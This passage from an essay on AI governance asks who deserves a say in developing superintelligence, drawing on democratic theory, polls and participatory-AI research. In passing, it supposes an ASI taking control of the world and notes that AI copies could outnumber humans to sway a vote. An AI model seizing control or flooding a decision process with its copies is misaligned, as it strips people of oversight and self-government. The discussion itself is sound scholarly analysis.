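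One reply is that no large technology has ever had everyone's consent. Nobody asked the whole world about coal, cars or nuclear power, and requiring everyone's consent would have stopped all three. This is a good argument against requiring unanimity, but a weaker one for leaving the decision to the developers, since legislatures eventually set rules for power stations and cars. The size of the risk matters too. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or one person in 7,000. A 1% risk of death from an ASI is about 70 times the yearly risk from road traffic.

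A single refusal would block everything. If just one person in a million said no, there would be 8,200 refusals, and they would override billions of people who might want the medicines that an ASI could discover. Bostrom and colleagues similarly warn that their own proposal for compensating people for risk should not discourage socially useful experiments. Innovators might do too little if they had to pay for all the risks they create but received nothing for the benefits to others. Still, a refusal is less final than a launch, because people who say no this year can change their minds next year.

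The most serious reply is that people will also die if we wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing ASI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ordinary ageing and disease, which an ASI might cure. Considering only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that it is often worth accepting even a high probability of catastrophe.

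It is easy to see how such a result comes about. Suppose that an average person has 40 years left, and that a successful ASI would let her live for 1,000. If the chance of disaster is p, launching gives her (1 − p) × 1,000 years on average, which is more than 40 as long as p is below 96%. The long life does nearly all the work in this calculation. A person who doubted that an ASI could deliver it, or who cared less about her nine-hundredth year than her fiftieth, would accept much less risk. (Bostrom's models allow for diminishing value of this kind, and he says that high risks often still come out as acceptable.)

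This calculation also compares launching now with never launching, but the practical choice is usually between launching now and launching later. If an ASI could prevent every death from its first day, a year's delay would lead to about 60 million deaths. The delay would save more lives than that, on average, if it lowered the risk of everyone's death by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The choice therefore depends heavily on how quickly safety research is improving, which nobody knows. Anyone who also counts the people who would be born later should be willing to wait much longer for a small gain in safety.

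Halting the development of artificial superintelligence would have drawbacks besides the loss of lives that the technology might have saved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a halt, but acknowledges that this would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he is 65, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

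I think the comparison with surgery helps the other side more than Bostrom's.

A surgeon must get a patient's consent before operating, and a good surgeon accepts a refusal even if the operation would, on average, lengthen the patient's life. The developer of an artificial superintelligence would affect everyone at once, so people who wanted to refuse could not. Unanimous consent is impossible, but none of the replies to this objection shows that the developers' own approval is enough.

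### Sharing the benefits with those who share the risk

Bostrom and colleagues propose compensating people for the risk instead. They give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would share the danger from a superintelligent system, so they argue that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits if things turn out well. Under their general rule, the Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers should consider arranging compensation for the risk itself when one person's activity endangers others, especially if the victims could not be compensated after the harm, for example because they would be dead.

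This might be cheap for a world with a working ASI. In the paper's example, 5% of the world's income pays for excellent healthcare and a basic income of $40,000 a year for every person alive. The world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, which is about six doublings. World income per person has lately doubled about every 35 years, and at that rate six doublings would take about two centuries. But the economist Robin Hanson has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level AI arrives.

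The powerful also have a selfish reason to agree to share, at least for now. Nobody knows who will build the first ASI, so a promise to share the gains works like insurance for all of them. The same reasoning applies to sharing power. The paper suggests that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

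The principle gives the girl generous consideration but still no say, because someone else would have decided that the risk was worth taking and what her share should be. She would receive that share only if things went well, and she would have to rely on the winner to keep a promise that nobody could enforce any longer. A binding agreement made before anyone has a decisive advantage would be worth much more to her.

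### What the public has asked for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. More than 71,000 people have now signed the statement, a tiny fraction of the world's population.

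The statement demands public buy-in as well as safety, so the public could reject an ASI even if scientists agreed that it would be safe. But the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how to measure its agreement, or how large a majority counts as "strong". These are much the same choices about standing, measurement and aggregation that Baum says designers cannot avoid.

The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, after giving them short descriptions of the technology. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible". Fortune (2025) described the 64% as wanting to wait for proof of safety, but Transformer reports that 30%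 chose "never", which leaves 34% who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe and controllable. When asked who should determine the path of advanced AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, followed closely by national government agencies.

A campaign group ran that survey, so other polls are a useful check. The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans in 2023. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63% of voters in that poll said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. In September 2026, the firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. The question combined the pause with the ban, so it is hard to tell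 how many would have supported the ban alone.

Polls by news organisations that asked broader questions had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, which found that Americans want to slow AI down but that very few want to stop it completely, partly because most think the country needs it to compete. In an Associated Press-NORC poll in October, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who worries about self-driving trucks and machines that turn on people, as saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

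Support for caution about superintelligence looks solid in the United States, and people can hold this view and still want ordinary AI. But Americans are only about 4% of the people who would share the risk, and none of these polls included the girl in Azerbaijan.

### What AI company employees have asked for

Some of the people building these systems also want a way to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. As Nolan notes, they do not ask any company to slow down now. They worry that AI may soon do much of the work of designing its successors, while competition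 stops any one company or country from slowing down alone.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites a count showing that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI nonetheless both endorsed it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about ASI, thought the letter too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

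The letter would not give outsiders a say by itself, since it makes its request to one government. But a public vote against building an ASI would have little effect if no government could check whether companies and other countries were complying. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, wants democratic processes to decide the pace of AI, but points out that they can't while the public and policymakers lack basic information about what the companies are training and using internally.

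## Whether being affected gives a right to a say

A democratic process needs a list of voters. If Americans alone decide how fast companies may develop AI, a girl in Azerbaijan will live with the result without having had a say in the decision. The best-known argument for adding her to the list is the all-affected principle.

The modern form of the all-affected principle comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have "the right to participate in that government". He thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion that anyone would find. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea back to the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian, which contains the rule that all must approve what touches all similarly. In Roman law this rule covered private matters, such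 as the affairs of a child with several guardians.

Fung and Gray illustrate the principle with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas uses a giant gun to fire sulphur into the atmosphere, where it reflects sunlight and cools the planet. Some places get a milder climate or escape flooding, while others get worse storms. Texas is too libertarian to object, and the US government is too dysfunctional to notice. Other countries respond by sending spies or, in one case, soldiers.

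Suppose instead that the United States was well governed, and its people expected to gain from the gun and voted for it. American democracy would have worked as intended, but the people facing the storms would still have had no legal way to influence the decision. Under the all-affected principle, they should have had one.

Dahl's wording covers only governments, which leaves out the billionaire, Tesla and OpenAI. Most contributors to Fung and Gray's book therefore extend the principle to companies, charities and even individuals. Without that extension, the principle would apply to a law about car speeds but not to a carmaker's default setting.

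Dahl had doubts about the principle himself. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them. Dahl also wondered whether people who pay more tax should get more votes, since tax decisions affect them more.

### Goodin's argument for including nearly everyone

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin argued for the conclusion that troubled Dahl. His argument, which Lagerspetz (2015) sets out in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, starts from a puzzle about the word "affected".

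If only the people a decision affects should vote on it, whichever group votes can turn out to be the wrong one. For example, a city might have to send its driverless taxis down either Ash Street or Birch Street, when nobody wants them on their own street. If Ash Street's residents vote, they will choose Birch Street. The decision will then change life only on Birch Street, so only its residents should have voted. Letting them vote instead would lead to the same problem, because they would choose Ash Street.

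The reasoning goes as follows:

1. What the city decides determines whom the decision affects.
2. Who votes determines what the city decides.
3. The city therefore cannot work out who should vote by asking whom the decision will affect.
4. To avoid leaving out the right people, it must include everyone whom any of the options might affect.

So far this gives residents of both streets a vote, which seems right. But the city could also have spent the money on buses, a hospital, or flood defences in Bangladesh. Any dollar or hour spent on one purpose could have benefited somebody if spent on another. Whoever writes the list of options also has a lot of power over the result, so Goodin thinks everyone should be able to vote on what goes on the list. He concludes that, ideally, almost everyone alive would have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere".

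The weakest part of Goodin's argument is the step from two streets to the whole world. It counts every benefit that someone might have received as a stake in the decision, however unlikely anyone was to provide it. City officials could reply that they were never going to pay for flood defences in Bangladesh. Goodin's supporters can answer that we should expect officials to say this when the people of Bangladesh have no vote. Limiting the electorate to people affected by the realistic options would help, but someone would have to decide which options are realistic.

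Goodin argues that including too many people does no harm, because if people vote according to their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz objects that real voters often follow trivial interests, prejudices or mistaken ideas about what is good for them. In his example, a decision affects 1,000 people but not the other million voters, which leaves the 1,000 at the mercy of everyone else.

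The argument fails even if the million do vote at random. In a million coin tosses, the gap between heads and tails is typically around 1,000, so if all 1,000 affected people voted the same way, they would still lose about one time in six. If everyone else in the world voted at random, the 1,000 would lose almost half the time, so including everyone is harmless only if people with nothing at stake don't vote.

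Goodin admits that a worldwide vote on everything is not feasible, and says we should look for the arrangement that comes closest. Lagerspetz replies that we can no longer use the principle to work out which arrangement is closest. If the whole world can't vote on the speed of cars in California, it doesn't follow that all Americans should, rather than Californians or the residents of one town. The reasons against a world vote may also be reasons against a national one. People had wanted to use the principle to draw boundaries between electorates, but on Goodin's reading the ideal has no boundaries.

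In a later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin comes closer to giving a test. He argues that electorates follow territory because neighbours used to have the most frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings with one another, which made it sensible for them to decide things together. Trade, war and pollution now create such ties between people who live far apart. Where the ties are strong enough, he would extend the vote, perhaps only on the kinds of law that regularly affect outsiders. By this test, a farmer on a flood plain has some claim to a say in the countries whose cars warm the climate. The effect on her is almost certain and constant, though any one country's cars may not affect her very deeply.

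### Narrower versions of the principle

Critics complain that the principle is circular and threatens privacy, as well as being too broad. The circularity arises because we can't settle who belongs to "the people" by a vote without first deciding who may vote on that, and so on forever. The all-affected principle was meant to stop this regress by giving an answer that doesn't depend on any vote. Goodin's two streets show that the regress returns if "affected" means actually affected. Including everyone the decision might affect stops the regress but makes the electorate enormous.

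People usually make the privacy objection with a story from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Several people want to marry someone who loves another person. That person's choice of whom to marry may affect the rejected suitors more than anything else that year, but nobody thinks they should have a vote on it. Lagerspetz raises a similar problem about "nosy" preferences, such as those of a religious fundamentalist who suffers at the thought that his neighbours may be gay. A global chatbot would give people many more such things to be upset about, because it answers questions about religion and sex that some people think nobody should ask.

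Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, answers these objections by counting only essential interests, which are interests in self-development (being able to develop one's abilities) and self-determination (governing one's own life, alone and with others). Food, shelter, education and security qualify, but getting a ticket for a new film does not. The suitors have no claim because giving them a vote would take away someone else's control over her own life.

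Warren thinks the absurd breadth also disappears, because it depends on assuming that every effect gives people an equal vote. On his view, a person's claim to a say grows with the effect on their essential interests, and influence can take forms other than voting, including protest, a right to go to court, and groups that argue on people's behalf. Another worry is that each person's influence shrinks to almost nothing in a very large electorate. Warren would respond with separate bodies for single issues such as trade or climate. He thinks people should create these bodies where none exist, and he counts the Paris climate agreement as a step in that direction.

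Warren's test is easier to use than Goodin's principle, but it depends heavily on what we count as one decision. No single car trip damages anyone's essential interests, so if we judge trips one at a time, outsiders never get a say. But the default speed of a whole fleet, over many years, can help to flood a farmer's field. Anyone applying Warren's test to cars should therefore apply it to the default speed.

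In his own chapter of the book he edited with Fung, Gray focuses on the power behind decisions rather than their effects. As Fung and Gray summarise his view, influence should go to people who need it to protect themselves against domination, or against having other people's judgement replace theirs. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's life as it pleases, whether or not it ever does. The rejected suitors have lost something important to them, but nobody dominates them.

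Suppose a company can release an ASI but has so far decided not to. A principle about actual effects gives outsiders no complaint, because nothing has happened to anyone yet. On Gray's view they already have one, because their safety depends on the company not changing its mind. This is an advantage with a technology that might leave nobody able to complain afterwards. His view is less helpful with climate change, where the harm comes from millions of drivers and many manufacturers, few of whom have much power over the farmer on their own.

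### A say only for those who must obey

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people who must obey a decision or the authority that makes it. Lagerspetz notes that the all-subjected principle, rather than the all-affected one, historically drove the expansion of the vote. For example, Olympe de Gouges, a feminist of the French Revolution, argued that if women could be executed, they should also be able to enter the legislature.

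The all-subjected principle avoids the puzzle of the two streets. Residents of both streets must obey the city's laws whichever route it chooses, so the city knows who its voters are before it decides. The principle also gives Nozick's suitors no say, because nobody has ordered them to do anything.

But the principle leaves out the farmer on the flood plain. California's speed limit binds drivers there, whose emissions may help to flood her field, but no Californian law binds her. Warren objects that the principle excludes, by definition, the problems that arise because countries now depend so much on one another. Its defenders could reply that the farmer has a claim against the harm itself, which she could press without voting in California.

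It also covers more people than it seems to. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that states apply some of their laws to foreigners abroad, for example by prosecuting people who counterfeit their currency, commit piracy or plan acts of terrorism. Under this principle, those foreigners should have a vote, at least on those laws. The same reasoning produces an odd result for AI. An American company that sells an AI system in Europe must obey the European Union's AI Act. Its owners could therefore claim a say in European law, while people in Bangladesh who suffer from what the company does in America could not claim one in American law.

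Suppose people have a right to a say only if they are subject to someone's orders. While a company is developing an ASI, people outside its country have no such right, because they don't have to obey anyone involved. If the ASI later took control and started giving orders, everyone would have the right, but nobody could enforce it by then. If it instead used up what people need to live without giving them orders, they would never be subject to it and so would never gain the right.

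One could reply that building a system capable of ruling the world is like founding a government, and that its future subjects should have a say in the founding. This extension seems reasonable, but it counts people who might become subject to the system, just as Goodin counts people whom a decision might affect, so it again gives nearly everyone a say. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best version of the all-subjected principle has serious difficulties. They suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle, which would be needed to supplement it anyway.

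### Weighting votes by stake

Much of the absurdity in Goodin's conclusion comes from giving an equal vote to people with very unequal stakes. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, propose that a person's vote on a decision should count in proportion to how much the decision affects her interests. Her weight is her share of everyone's stakes:

weight = own stake / sum of all stakes

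They call this the Independent Proportionality Criterion. "Independent" means that a person's weight in one decision doesn't depend on how much influence she has over other decisions. The criterion is based on personal autonomy, the idea that people should be the authors of their own lives and co-authors of the collective decisions that shape those lives.

They give an example with three people and three proposals, to which we can add numbers. Each proposal benefits a different person by 10 and harms each of the other two by 1. With equal votes, every proposal loses by two to one. If votes are weighted by how much each person stands to gain or lose, the person who gains has 10 of the 12 votes, or 83%, so all three proposals pass. Each person then gains 10 once and loses 1 twice, and ends up 8 better off.

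Fung and Gray point out that some institutions already work roughly like this. A school's parent–teacher association is normally open only to that school's parents and teachers.

Suppose a passenger gains $1 from a trip whose emissions cost everyone else in the world a total of one cent, or roughly a trillionth of a dollar each. If everyone votes for their own interests and all votes are equal, the others outvote the passenger by billions to one. If votes are weighted by stakes, the passenger has 99% of the vote ($1 out of $1.01) and the trip goes ahead, which is clearly the sensible result in this case.

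The speed calculations for the petrol car, with time worth $20 an hour and climate damage at $200 per tonne of CO2, give less one-sided cases:

| Proposal | Passenger gains | Everyone else loses | Passenger's weight | Weighted vote | Equal votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The trip in the example | $1.00 | $0.01 | 99% | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 100 km at 122 km/h instead of 110 | $0.73 | $0.48 | 60% | Allowed | Forbidden |
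| 100 km at 138 km/h instead of 122 | $0.33 | $0.74 | 31% | Forbidden | Forbidden |

With equal votes, a majority who are not delayed could keep slowing the car down for tiny benefits to themselves. This is partly because they are voting on one stranger's trip. If they were voting on a rule for all cars, many would consider the delay to their own trips. With weighted votes, 122 km/h beats both the faster and the slower option. A designer would reach the same speed by adding the climate damage to the price of fuel. The two methods agree because a weighted vote passes exactly those proposals whose total gains exceed their total losses, provided that people vote for their own interests and stakes are measured in dollars.

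Measuring stakes in dollars would favour the rich. Angell and Huseby deny that their criterion favours them, because having a lot of money at stake doesn't necessarily mean having a strong interest. A billionaire may stand to lose millions on one of many investments, while a few poor people may lose a site their way of life depends on. The poor people's interests may well be stronger. Angell and Huseby add that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it.

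This answer is fair, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides how to convert money into interests. If a dollar matters ten times as much to the people whom the climate harms as to the passenger, the weighted vote would settle on about 78 km/h instead of 122. Most arguments about the science would change the result by less.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would make a correction of this kind by giving more weight to people who are worse off than justice requires. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about what justice requires, and that settling those disagreements is one of the main reasons to hold votes. The correction could also give more weight to someone the decision barely affects than to someone whose plans depend on it.

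### An equal quantum of voting power

Goodin and Ana Tanasoca reject weighting votes by stake because it gives more total power to people with more interests. They would give everyone the same fixed amount of voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. A person who owns property in both Australia and the United States could vote in both countries, but her two fractions of a vote would add up to one.

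This changes the results for the car. Suppose the passenger has $50,000 at stake in all the decisions that affect her in a year, the average outsider has $10,000, and everyone divides their voting power in proportion to their stakes. The passenger still wins the vote on the $1 trip, by about 20 to 1, but she loses the vote on driving at 122 km/h instead of 110, by more than 3 to 1. Outsiders have less at stake overall, so each dollar they have at stake gets a larger share of their voting power. The equal quantum therefore limits the influence of wealth without anyone having to judge how much a dollar means to different people.

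It disadvantages people with many serious problems at once. If foreign emissions, foreign trade rules and a foreign AI project all threaten someone's life, she must split one vote among them, while someone with a single worry can use a whole vote on it. Angell and Huseby object on similar grounds. They imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden, who both fall in love with people in Australia. France is the more powerful country, so Albert already has more influence over the world than Brita. To offset this, he would get less say than Brita over Australia's border rules, though those rules matter as much to his life as to hers.

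The choice between these schemes matters much less for an ASI. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that the usual argument for "one person, one vote" assumes that people's stakes are roughly equal. This is only an approximation for most political decisions, but it is a fairly good one when everybody might die, although the young have more years to lose than the old. Most people would also have good reason to spend much of an equal quantum on such a decision. "One person, one vote" therefore suits decisions about an ASI better than decisions about the speed of a car.

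### Whether consideration is enough

One could accept all these calculations and still doubt that anybody needs to vote. If a designer who counts climate damage chooses 122 km/h, and a weighted vote of the whole world gives the same result, the vote seems a laborious way to confirm what she already knew. Perhaps outsiders have a right only to have their interests considered.

*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* gives another reason for this doubt, arguing that those who use the principle to defend global democracy don't explain clearly enough what is wrong with being affected. People affect one another all the time without doing anything wrong. If the wrong is the harm, the remedy seems to be to stop the harm or compensate for it. Goodin himself treats compensation as a fallback when the people who should have voted could not.

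The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposes a test that involves no actual voting. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a rational discussion. Lagerspetz points out that this discussion can be hypothetical, so the test can include people who are not yet born. The all-affected principle, as he understands it, cannot include them. Someone may speak for future generations, but they can't choose or dismiss her, so in his view they don't participate through her and their rights don't require that they have her. Yet it would be strange if the people who stand to lose most from climate change were owed nothing because they can't participate. Anyone who defends a right to a say therefore also needs to accept that people who can't have one are owed consideration.

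One reply is that the designer doesn't know what people's interests are, but that is only a reason to consult them, which doesn't require giving them any power. The billionaire's sulphur would help some places and harm others, and people in each place would know things about their own area that he doesn't. He could learn these things by asking them and still decide alone.

A better reply is that he might not act on what he learns, since he may have his own reasons to carry on. Fung and Gray mention laws that oblige decision-makers to review how their decisions affect other people's interests, which they count as a weak form of influence. Such a review is closer to consideration than to influence, because the people affected don't control its conclusions. But a court that could overturn a careless review would give them some protection.

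The consideration view has the most difficulty when people disagree about values. Two people of the same age and health may have the same stake in an ASI, yet one would accept a 5% risk of death for a good chance of a much longer life, while the other would refuse a risk of 1%. A developer who knows all this still has no neutral way to decide. Whatever she does, she replaces the judgement of at least one of them with her own, which is the other complaint that Gray thinks democracy should answer. A vote also overrides the losers' judgement, but at least they took part on the same terms as everyone else.

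How much this matters depends on the decision. With a car's default speed, people mostly disagree about how large the damage is and how to price it, and outsiders lose very little if nobody asks them about each setting. They would get most of what they are owed if carmakers had to account for the damage at a price set by an authority that outsiders could influence. With an ASI, people mainly disagree about whether to take the risk at all. Taking outsiders' interests into account is not enough on its own there, unless one thinks that only outcomes matter and trusts the developers to choose better than everyone else.

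### Who decides who counts

Whichever of these principles is used, someone has to apply it before the first vote. Baum's point about standing, that designers must decide at the outset whose views count, is therefore a problem for political theorists as well as programmers. Weighting by stake adds to this problem, because someone must also decide which interests qualify and how much weight each gets.

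Goodin's answer is to include everyone, but that still requires deciding who counts as everyone. Lagerspetz limits the all-affected principle to competent adults, explicitly to set aside arguments about children, animals and future generations. Baum notes that about a quarter of the people alive are under 15. Even a developer who wants to consult the whole world has to decide to do so before consulting anyone.

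Some choices about who gets a say are still better than others. The men who first gave women the vote could have refused, but women would still have had a claim to it. Fung and Gray suggest a modest use for the all-affected principle, as a "tripwire" for decisions that harm the important interests of people who have no influence over them. When that happens, somebody should investigate. A developer can do that now, without knowing how much weight each person's vote should have.

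The people who set the rules may also have a reason to distort them in their own favor. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people could try to control what an AI learns from society by changing society itself, through policies on how many children people have or even through genocide. This kind of manipulation would be much easier if AI systems themselves ever had standing. Baum notes in an earlier paper that AIs are easy to copy in large numbers and could outnumber humans, so a company that wanted to win a vote could run more copies.

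## Why asking everyone affected breaks down

Suppose a carmaker wants to ask everyone affected by one of its settings. It has a million self-driving petrol cars on the road and must choose their default speed on open motorways, either 122 or 138 km/h. As in the speed example, the faster setting is worth about $50 a year to each owner and does about $111 a year of climate damage per car. Together, the owners gain $50 million a year, while the world loses $111 million, or about 1.4 cents per person.

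To ask everyone, the company would have to:

1. find the people affected
2. reach them
3. inform them
4. learn their views
5. combine those views into one decision
6. make the result bind

Researchers have studied many attempts to involve people in designing AI, an approach called participatory AI. Nearly all of these involve users, patients, data workers and others who are much closer to the system than someone whom a car harms through its effect on the climate. A project that struggles to involve people nearby will probably do worse with people on another continent.

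### Finding the people affected

Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so in one sense the company already knows whom it affects: everyone alive and everyone who will be born while the warming lasts. But to learn which of them have much to lose, it has to predict what warming will do in each place.

Designers tend to think of people much closer to the car. A teaching page from Utrecht University uses the driver of the other car in a collision as its example of an indirect stakeholder, and a similar page from Northeastern University lists pedestrians near an autonomous car. Students who learn from these examples might never consider people as far away as Bangladesh.

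*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research articles about AI systems built with some form of participation, and drew on interviews with 12 of the articles' authors. In 74 of the 80 projects, the leaders picked the participants themselves. One interviewee's team started with the people it could easily contact and left out those the system was meant to benefit.

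Companies also leave out people they know about. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI, mostly about one system that each had worked on. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. For affected non-users, the figures were 32% and 11%. Teams that expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve it. The survey probably attracted people interested in the subject, so the industry as a whole may do even worse.

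Some of the people whom the speed affects can't answer for themselves and would need a proxy. The company can estimate how many people will be born later and where they will live, but it can't ask them anything. A two-year-old can't understand the question, and the law usually gives older children no power to decide. The company could wait for today's toddlers to grow up, but by then the cars would already have done their driving.

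### Reaching them

If the company gives up on future people and asks everyone alive for one hour, the time adds up to

8.2 billion hours ÷ 2,000 hours per working year ≈ 4 million working years

At $5 an hour, an hour of everyone's time costs $41 billion, about 370 times the yearly damage from the faster setting. It could be worth spending that hour once on a bigger question, such as how to program all the world's self-driving cars, which might change climate damage by $60 billion a year. But a car has many settings, and companies keep changing them. Asking everyone a hundred such questions a year would take up 5% of the world's working time.

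These figures leave out the interviewers' time. If an interviewer had to sit with each person for the hour, 100,000 interviewers would need 41 years. Roughly 130 million people turn 15 every year, and keeping up with them would take 65,000 interviewers.

An online questionnaire would be far cheaper, but it would miss the roughly one quarter of the world's people who don't use the internet. Many of them are poor people in hot countries, whom warming is likely to hurt most. India collected more than 640 million votes over six weeks in its 2024 election, but it has an electoral roll and sends officials to remote villages. No carmaker has a roll of the world's population, and most people would not want a carmaker to have one.

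Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, found a similar problem among people who are much easier to trace. They interviewed 12 people with indirect ties to AI: researchers, developers, activists and data workers, who write, label or moderate the material that trains AI models. A researcher they call Maddie said that nobody can get consent from every person whose writing is in a large dataset, but then added that it would be possible if better platforms let each user opt in or out. Sabrina, a volunteer moderator, said that companies already know how to ask for consent but don't because nothing forces them to.

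So when a company fails to ask people who have an account with it, that is partly a choice. The farmer on the flood plain has no account with the carmaker. She also has no influence on the car, so she doesn't fit the study's definition of a secondary stakeholder, which covers people who influence an AI system without having a direct contract with it.

### Why most people would stay away

Even if the question reaches people, most have little reason to answer it. The average person loses 1.4 cents a year from the faster setting. At $5 an hour, answering is worth about ten seconds of her time, even if her answer alone would decide the outcome.

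Her answer would almost certainly not settle it. The economist Anthony Downs explained the general problem in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). A person who thinks only of her own interests will vote if

p × B > C

where p is the chance that her vote decides the result, B is what she gains if her side wins, and C is what voting costs her. If six billion people vote and each is equally likely to go either way, p is about one in 100,000. If one side has a clear lead, p is much smaller still. Downs argued that it is also rational for most voters to stay ignorant, because studying the question takes hours and is just as unlikely to change the outcome.

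A superintelligent system raises the stakes enormously, but this problem remains. By American regulators' figures, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth over $100,000 to a person. A one-in-100,000 chance of averting that risk is therefore worth about a dollar, which would pay for a few minutes of her time.

Yet hundreds of millions of people vote in national elections. Some see it as a duty, and some vote for other people's sake. Choosing the slower setting would leave the world $61 million a year better off, counting the owners' loss, so a one-in-100,000 chance of bringing that about is worth $610. Someone who cared about strangers as much as herself should therefore answer the carmaker's question, but few people care that much, especially about the default speed of a foreign car.

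The carmaker has a strong incentive to campaign for the setting. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will organise more easily than a large group whose members each have a little, even if the large group has more at stake in total. If the company can charge its customers a tenth of what the extra speed is worth to them, it earns $5 million a year, which would pay for several lobbyists and an advertising campaign. The people who lose have $111 million at stake, but each would benefit from a campaign against the setting whether or not she helped to pay for it, so most would leave it to somebody else.

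An open invitation would therefore attract mainly car owners, company employees and a few committed environmentalists. The company could pay everyone for the hour, but that would cost $41 billion.

### Informing them

Participants need to know what they are deciding, including why experts disagree about the damage from a tonne of CO2. People who have never heard of that dispute can't give a useful answer without help. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that unless somebody explains what the design choices do, members of the community "just cannot discuss it".

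Ajmani and colleagues describe participation as a ladder in which people must first be informed, then consent, and only then gain agency, the power to shape the outcome. Their interviewees often got no further than the first step. Katie, who used to label data online, said that most workers skip long consent forms because "time is money". Fiona, a paid content moderator, felt informed when she agreed to the job, having heard at her interview that the work might be slightly challenging. She had not been told that she would have to watch violent videos from the war in her home country.

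Kayla, an activist in the same study, supports teaching the public about AI but asks why people should need so much teaching. Nobody expects us to understand our kitchen appliances, because regulators and manufacturers are supposed to make them safe. Her complaint seems fair, since a carmaker that will listen to the farmer only after she has studied vehicle emissions is giving her unpaid work.

More teaching can't help when nobody knows the answer. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change, but people can't foresee what it will do. By the time they can see its effects, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, researchers couldn't measure how far Waymo's driverless taxis drive empty until the cars were on the road, and they still don't know how much extra travel the service causes.

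The carmaker can change a default speed by updating its software, but it can't undo the decisions of people who moved further from work because the commute became comfortable. An ASI is the extreme case, because nobody could change it after a takeover.

### Learning their views

A well-informed person still has to express her view in a form that engineers can use. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) want feedback that is natural to give, is informative about people's values, and is usable for training an AI. Comments typed into a text box do well on the first two criteria but are hard to use for training. If people sorted a chatbot's answers alphabetically, developers could use the data but would learn nothing about anyone's values.

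A preferred speed in kilometres per hour is easy to collect and program, but a farmer who has never driven on a motorway may not have one. She may well have a view on how much of her harvest a stranger's convenience is worth. The company would need the same disputed estimates of climate damage as before to turn that view into a speed.

People's views also change while researchers are asking about them. In one project that Delgado and colleagues studied, participants compared pairs of options for sharing out resources. Some began by thinking only of resources near their own homes, then started to wonder about poverty and income elsewhere as they worked through the comparisons. By the end, many had quite different priorities. The researcher compared the task to "trying to hit a moving target". The later answers were probably more thoughtful, but they also depended on which comparisons the researchers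 chose to show.

Most projects would not detect such a change, since 57 of the 68 in the sample that asked for people's preferences or values did so only once. A few had people train a computer model to vote in their place, because nobody can vote a hundred times a day. But such a model goes out of date as soon as the person changes her mind.

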